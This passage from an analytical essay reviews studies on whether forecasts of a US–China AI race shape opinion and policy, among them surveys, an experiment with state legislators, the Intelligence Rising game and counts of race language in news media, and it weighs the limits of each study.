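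RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) describes a more competitive public. Of 2,000 Americans surveyed, 72 per cent rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10. People who knew more about AI rated it as more important, but they were no more worried than others about China leading. RAND infers that many Americans want their country to lead because AI looks promising. If so, their attitude would be closer to ordinary economic competition than to fear of a rival.

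### State legislators

An experiment on politicians is more relevant than one on voters because politicians write budgets. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes an experiment in which the researchers and a think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random. Some messages told a story, for example about growing competition between the United States and China, or about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet, and a comparison group received only basic facts about the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI.

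Legislators who received a story engaged 30 per cent more than the comparison group, and expert information increased engagement just as much. In 2021, messages about economic and geopolitical competition did no better than messages about social and ethical harm in either party. Talk of a race with China can therefore win a politician's attention, but so can talk of the harm AI might do.

The experiment measured interest, which is only weak evidence of how legislators would vote. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the academic paper on the experiment, refers to emails to legislative offices, so some of the clicks may have come from staff. State legislators also have no say over export controls or the Pentagon's budget. The people in Washington who decide these matters hear about China far more often, so another message might affect them less. But they also receive official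 forecasts from sources they trust more than an unsolicited email.

### A crisis scenario and estimates of cooperation

An online experiment with 42 participants tested whether imagining a crisis makes people expect more or less cooperation. All the participants came from the chat channel of an online community with a strong interest in AI risk. About half read a scenario in which they were the American president. Their advisers reported that a Chinese AI system had begun to improve itself rapidly and that China would soon give the system control of the country's armed forces. The advisers unanimously recommended a military strike, and 38 per cent of those who read the scenario authorised one.

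All 42 participants estimated the chance that the United States and China would cooperate in four ways during the next 100 years.

| Form of cooperation | Average estimate without scenario | Average estimate after scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |
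| Moving most AI research into a jointly monitored project | 13% | 20% |

All four estimates were higher among those who had read the scenario. If this was a real effect, a frightening forecast might make cooperation seem more likely, and so help prevent what it predicts. A combined test of the four questions gave a p-value of 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in a hundred.

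The experiment is only suggestive. Each group had about 21 people, so a single participant answering 100 per cent instead of zero would move the group's average by almost five points, which is nearly the whole difference between the groups on inspections. The participants already knew a lot about AI risk, and people new to the subject might react differently. Someone could also think cooperation is likely without supporting it, for example by expecting a treaty within a century while wanting to race this year.

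Two similar experiments, with 39 and 40 Americans, found no significant effect on attitudes to cooperation. One used much the same crisis, and the other led people step by step to consider whom they would trust with sole control of superintelligent AI. Support for cooperation was already very high in both, which left little room for a text to raise it. Average agreement that no single country should have sole control was above 6 on a scale of 1 to 7. In the crisis experiment, 90 per cent of conservatives and 20 per cent of liberals authorised the strike, yet the two groups held similar views on cooperation.

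### Chinese citizens and American trade barriers

For a forecast to help bring about a race, people in the rival country must react too. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China on responses to American trade barriers. Learning about American protectionism made Chinese citizens less supportive of trade. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result, and so did a trade experiment in Argentina. Part of the reason was a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular.

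These experiments concern what the American government did, not what it predicted, so they are most relevant to export controls.

A wish to retaliate need not lead to an AI race. China Pulse's *Chinese Public Expects to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (2026) found that more of the Chinese public wanted to answer American chip controls by restricting rare earth exports than by investing in domestic chips. The Chinese government has done both, so public preferences are an uncertain guide to its decisions.

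### Intelligence Rising

Unlike survey respondents, who answer once, players of Intelligence Rising face rivals who respond to their choices. In this role-playing game, teams represent governments and technology companies that are trying to build very advanced AI. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play.

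A typical game has four teams, two playing states and two playing companies. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among different technologies. Teams don't know what the others will choose that turn, and they can keep their own choices secret afterwards. A facilitator then works out what happens, using scores for each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber strength. Research gradually leads to "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams that build it roll dice to find out whether their system is safe.

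When players raced, they usually split into an American and a Chinese bloc. When one bloc was about to win, the other often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. In other games the two sides began negotiating near the end but usually failed to find terms that satisfied both. Even when they signed a hasty agreement, players often broke it, and the game ended in cyber or military conflict. The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several simulated years, and agreed on strict checks.

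Players who thought they had lost the race often stopped trying to catch up and attacked, unlike countries in Richardson's model, which build more arms when they fear a rival. A forecast that a rival is close to a decisive strategic advantage may therefore be more dangerous than a forecast that it is gaining ground, because extra spending no longer seems enough. The president in the crisis scenario faced a similar choice, although the advisers' unanimous recommendation pushed participants towards a strike.

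The race is largely built into the game. Its designers wanted players to experience a contest for advanced AI, and no comparison group started without one. The three facilitators, who had helped create the game and also wrote the paper, acknowledge that they may have pushed the story in particular directions. They relied mostly on memory, supplemented by written records of 17 of the 43 games. The players were also unusual, since at least 39 games included people working in or training for AI or AI governance, and five took place at conferences of effective altruists, many of whom worry about AI risk.

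TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game session in Paris in which the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator, Gruetzemacher, then announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The players chose the export ban, but its effect on those odds was the moderator's judgement. The game ended with an uncontrolled AI system wiping out humanity, an outcome that depends on the designers' view that advanced AI will arrive soon and is probably dangerous. Gruetzemacher told TIME that he wanted players to leave with a stronger sense of how quickly things could go wrong.

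Governments use similar exercises. Jake Sullivan told TIME that in 2022 he began a scenario-planning process on AGI in which American officials played out American and Chinese moves against each other. The details are classified. If players in such an exercise always start in a race, they may come away more certain that the real rival is racing without having learned anything new about that rival.

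A fairer test would run the same game many times and give only half the groups a briefing that the rival was close to success. The facilitators should not know which groups received it. If the briefed groups cut safety research or attacked more often, the briefing would probably be the cause.

### Counting race language

Counting words in newspapers and official texts can show how far talk of a race has spread outside the laboratory. *Mainframes*, a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, searched more than 4,000 articles published by Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs between 2012 and 2019 for language that presented AI as a competition, and recorded the purpose of that language. Most writers used it to explain the state of the world, but a growing share used it to call for change or to criticise the idea of a race. Americans who used it to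 call for change came mostly from technology companies, the Senate and the Department of Defense.

In *Contending Frames*, Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) extended the search to 325 American news sources and compared four ways of presenting AI. They found 125,567 articles from between 2012 and 2020 that mentioned AI.

| How articles presented AI | Uses, 2012–2020 | Year of highest share |
|---|---|---|
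| Competition | 1,702 | 2015 |
| Mass unemployment | 688 | 2015 |
| Source of great wealth | 670 | 2018 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 2015 |

Competition was the most common of the four, but fewer than 1.5 per cent of articles used it, and over 95 per cent used none of the four. The share of AI articles that mentioned competition peaked in 2015, two years before China's national plan, and later levelled off. Because the press kept publishing more about AI, readers could still come across the idea of a race more often every year. This may explain why a search for "AI arms race" returned many more results by 2018.

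The count includes more than rivalry between states, and some of the language counted had nothing to do with China. The software looked for words such as "rivalry", "battle" or "Sputnik" near a mention of AI, so an article about two companies competing for engineers could qualify. Three services that distribute company press releases, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses, or 30 per cent, with 380 coming from PR Newswire alone.

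Imbrie and colleagues suggest that tougher language in foreign-policy magazines before 2015 may have encouraged general newspapers to describe AI as a competition. The timing fits, but both kinds of outlet could have been reacting to the same advances in technology. Counting uses of a phrase can show when it spread and who used it, but not whether readers believed it or whether a budget would have been smaller without it.

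*Is technology governance changing* uses statistics to test whether public discussion of AI comes before policymakers' attention to it. It found signs of public influence only when people discussed AI in general or its role in economic innovation. This suggests that public worry about geopolitical rivalry did not lead policymakers' attention in the same way, perhaps because officials raised the subject themselves.

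*Why China is going it alone on technology* also counts terms in Chinese official texts, such as "chokepoint" and "self-reliance" in government documents from 2005 to 2022. Official concern about technological dependence rose twice, when the Chinese government discovered what the United States could do and what it was doing. Tan, Dallas and colleagues (2025), in *Driven to Self-Reliance*, explain that working with other countries helps a state catch up but also exposes it to coercion. The government documents reflect official thinking more closely than the military articles Zeng counted. They suggest that Beijing reacted to American power and actions, which is different from reacting to American predictions.

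### The response of a rival government

The studies cover most steps between a forecast and a race, though with different people at each step.

| Step | How researchers studied it | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Race talk spreads | Counts of news articles | The most common of four themes, but rare among all articles on AI |
| Politicians pay attention | Emails to state legislators | 30% more engagement, no more than for other stories |
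| Voters want to race | Survey experiment by GovAI | No clear effect from a call to stay ahead |
| People expect less cooperation | Crisis scenario with 42 participants | Slightly higher expectations of cooperation |
| Players act against a rival | Intelligence Rising | Losing side often attacks |
| Citizens of the rival country react | Survey experiments in China | Less support for trade and technology cooperation |
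| The rival government does more | None of these studies | Unknown |

None of these experiments tests how a rival government responds to a forecast, which is the fourth question of the causal test. The Chinese survey respondents were citizens with no budget to allocate, and the people who played China in Intelligence Rising were mostly in Britain and other Western countries. These players may have acted as they imagined Chinese leaders would, so the game's results may reflect Western beliefs about China without testing them.

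Researchers could run a more realistic experiment by giving serving or retired Chinese officials an American report, either with or without a race forecast, and asking them to recommend a budget. But the officials would know that no money depended on their answers, and the Chinese government, which keeps its real deliberations secret, would have little reason to let them take part.
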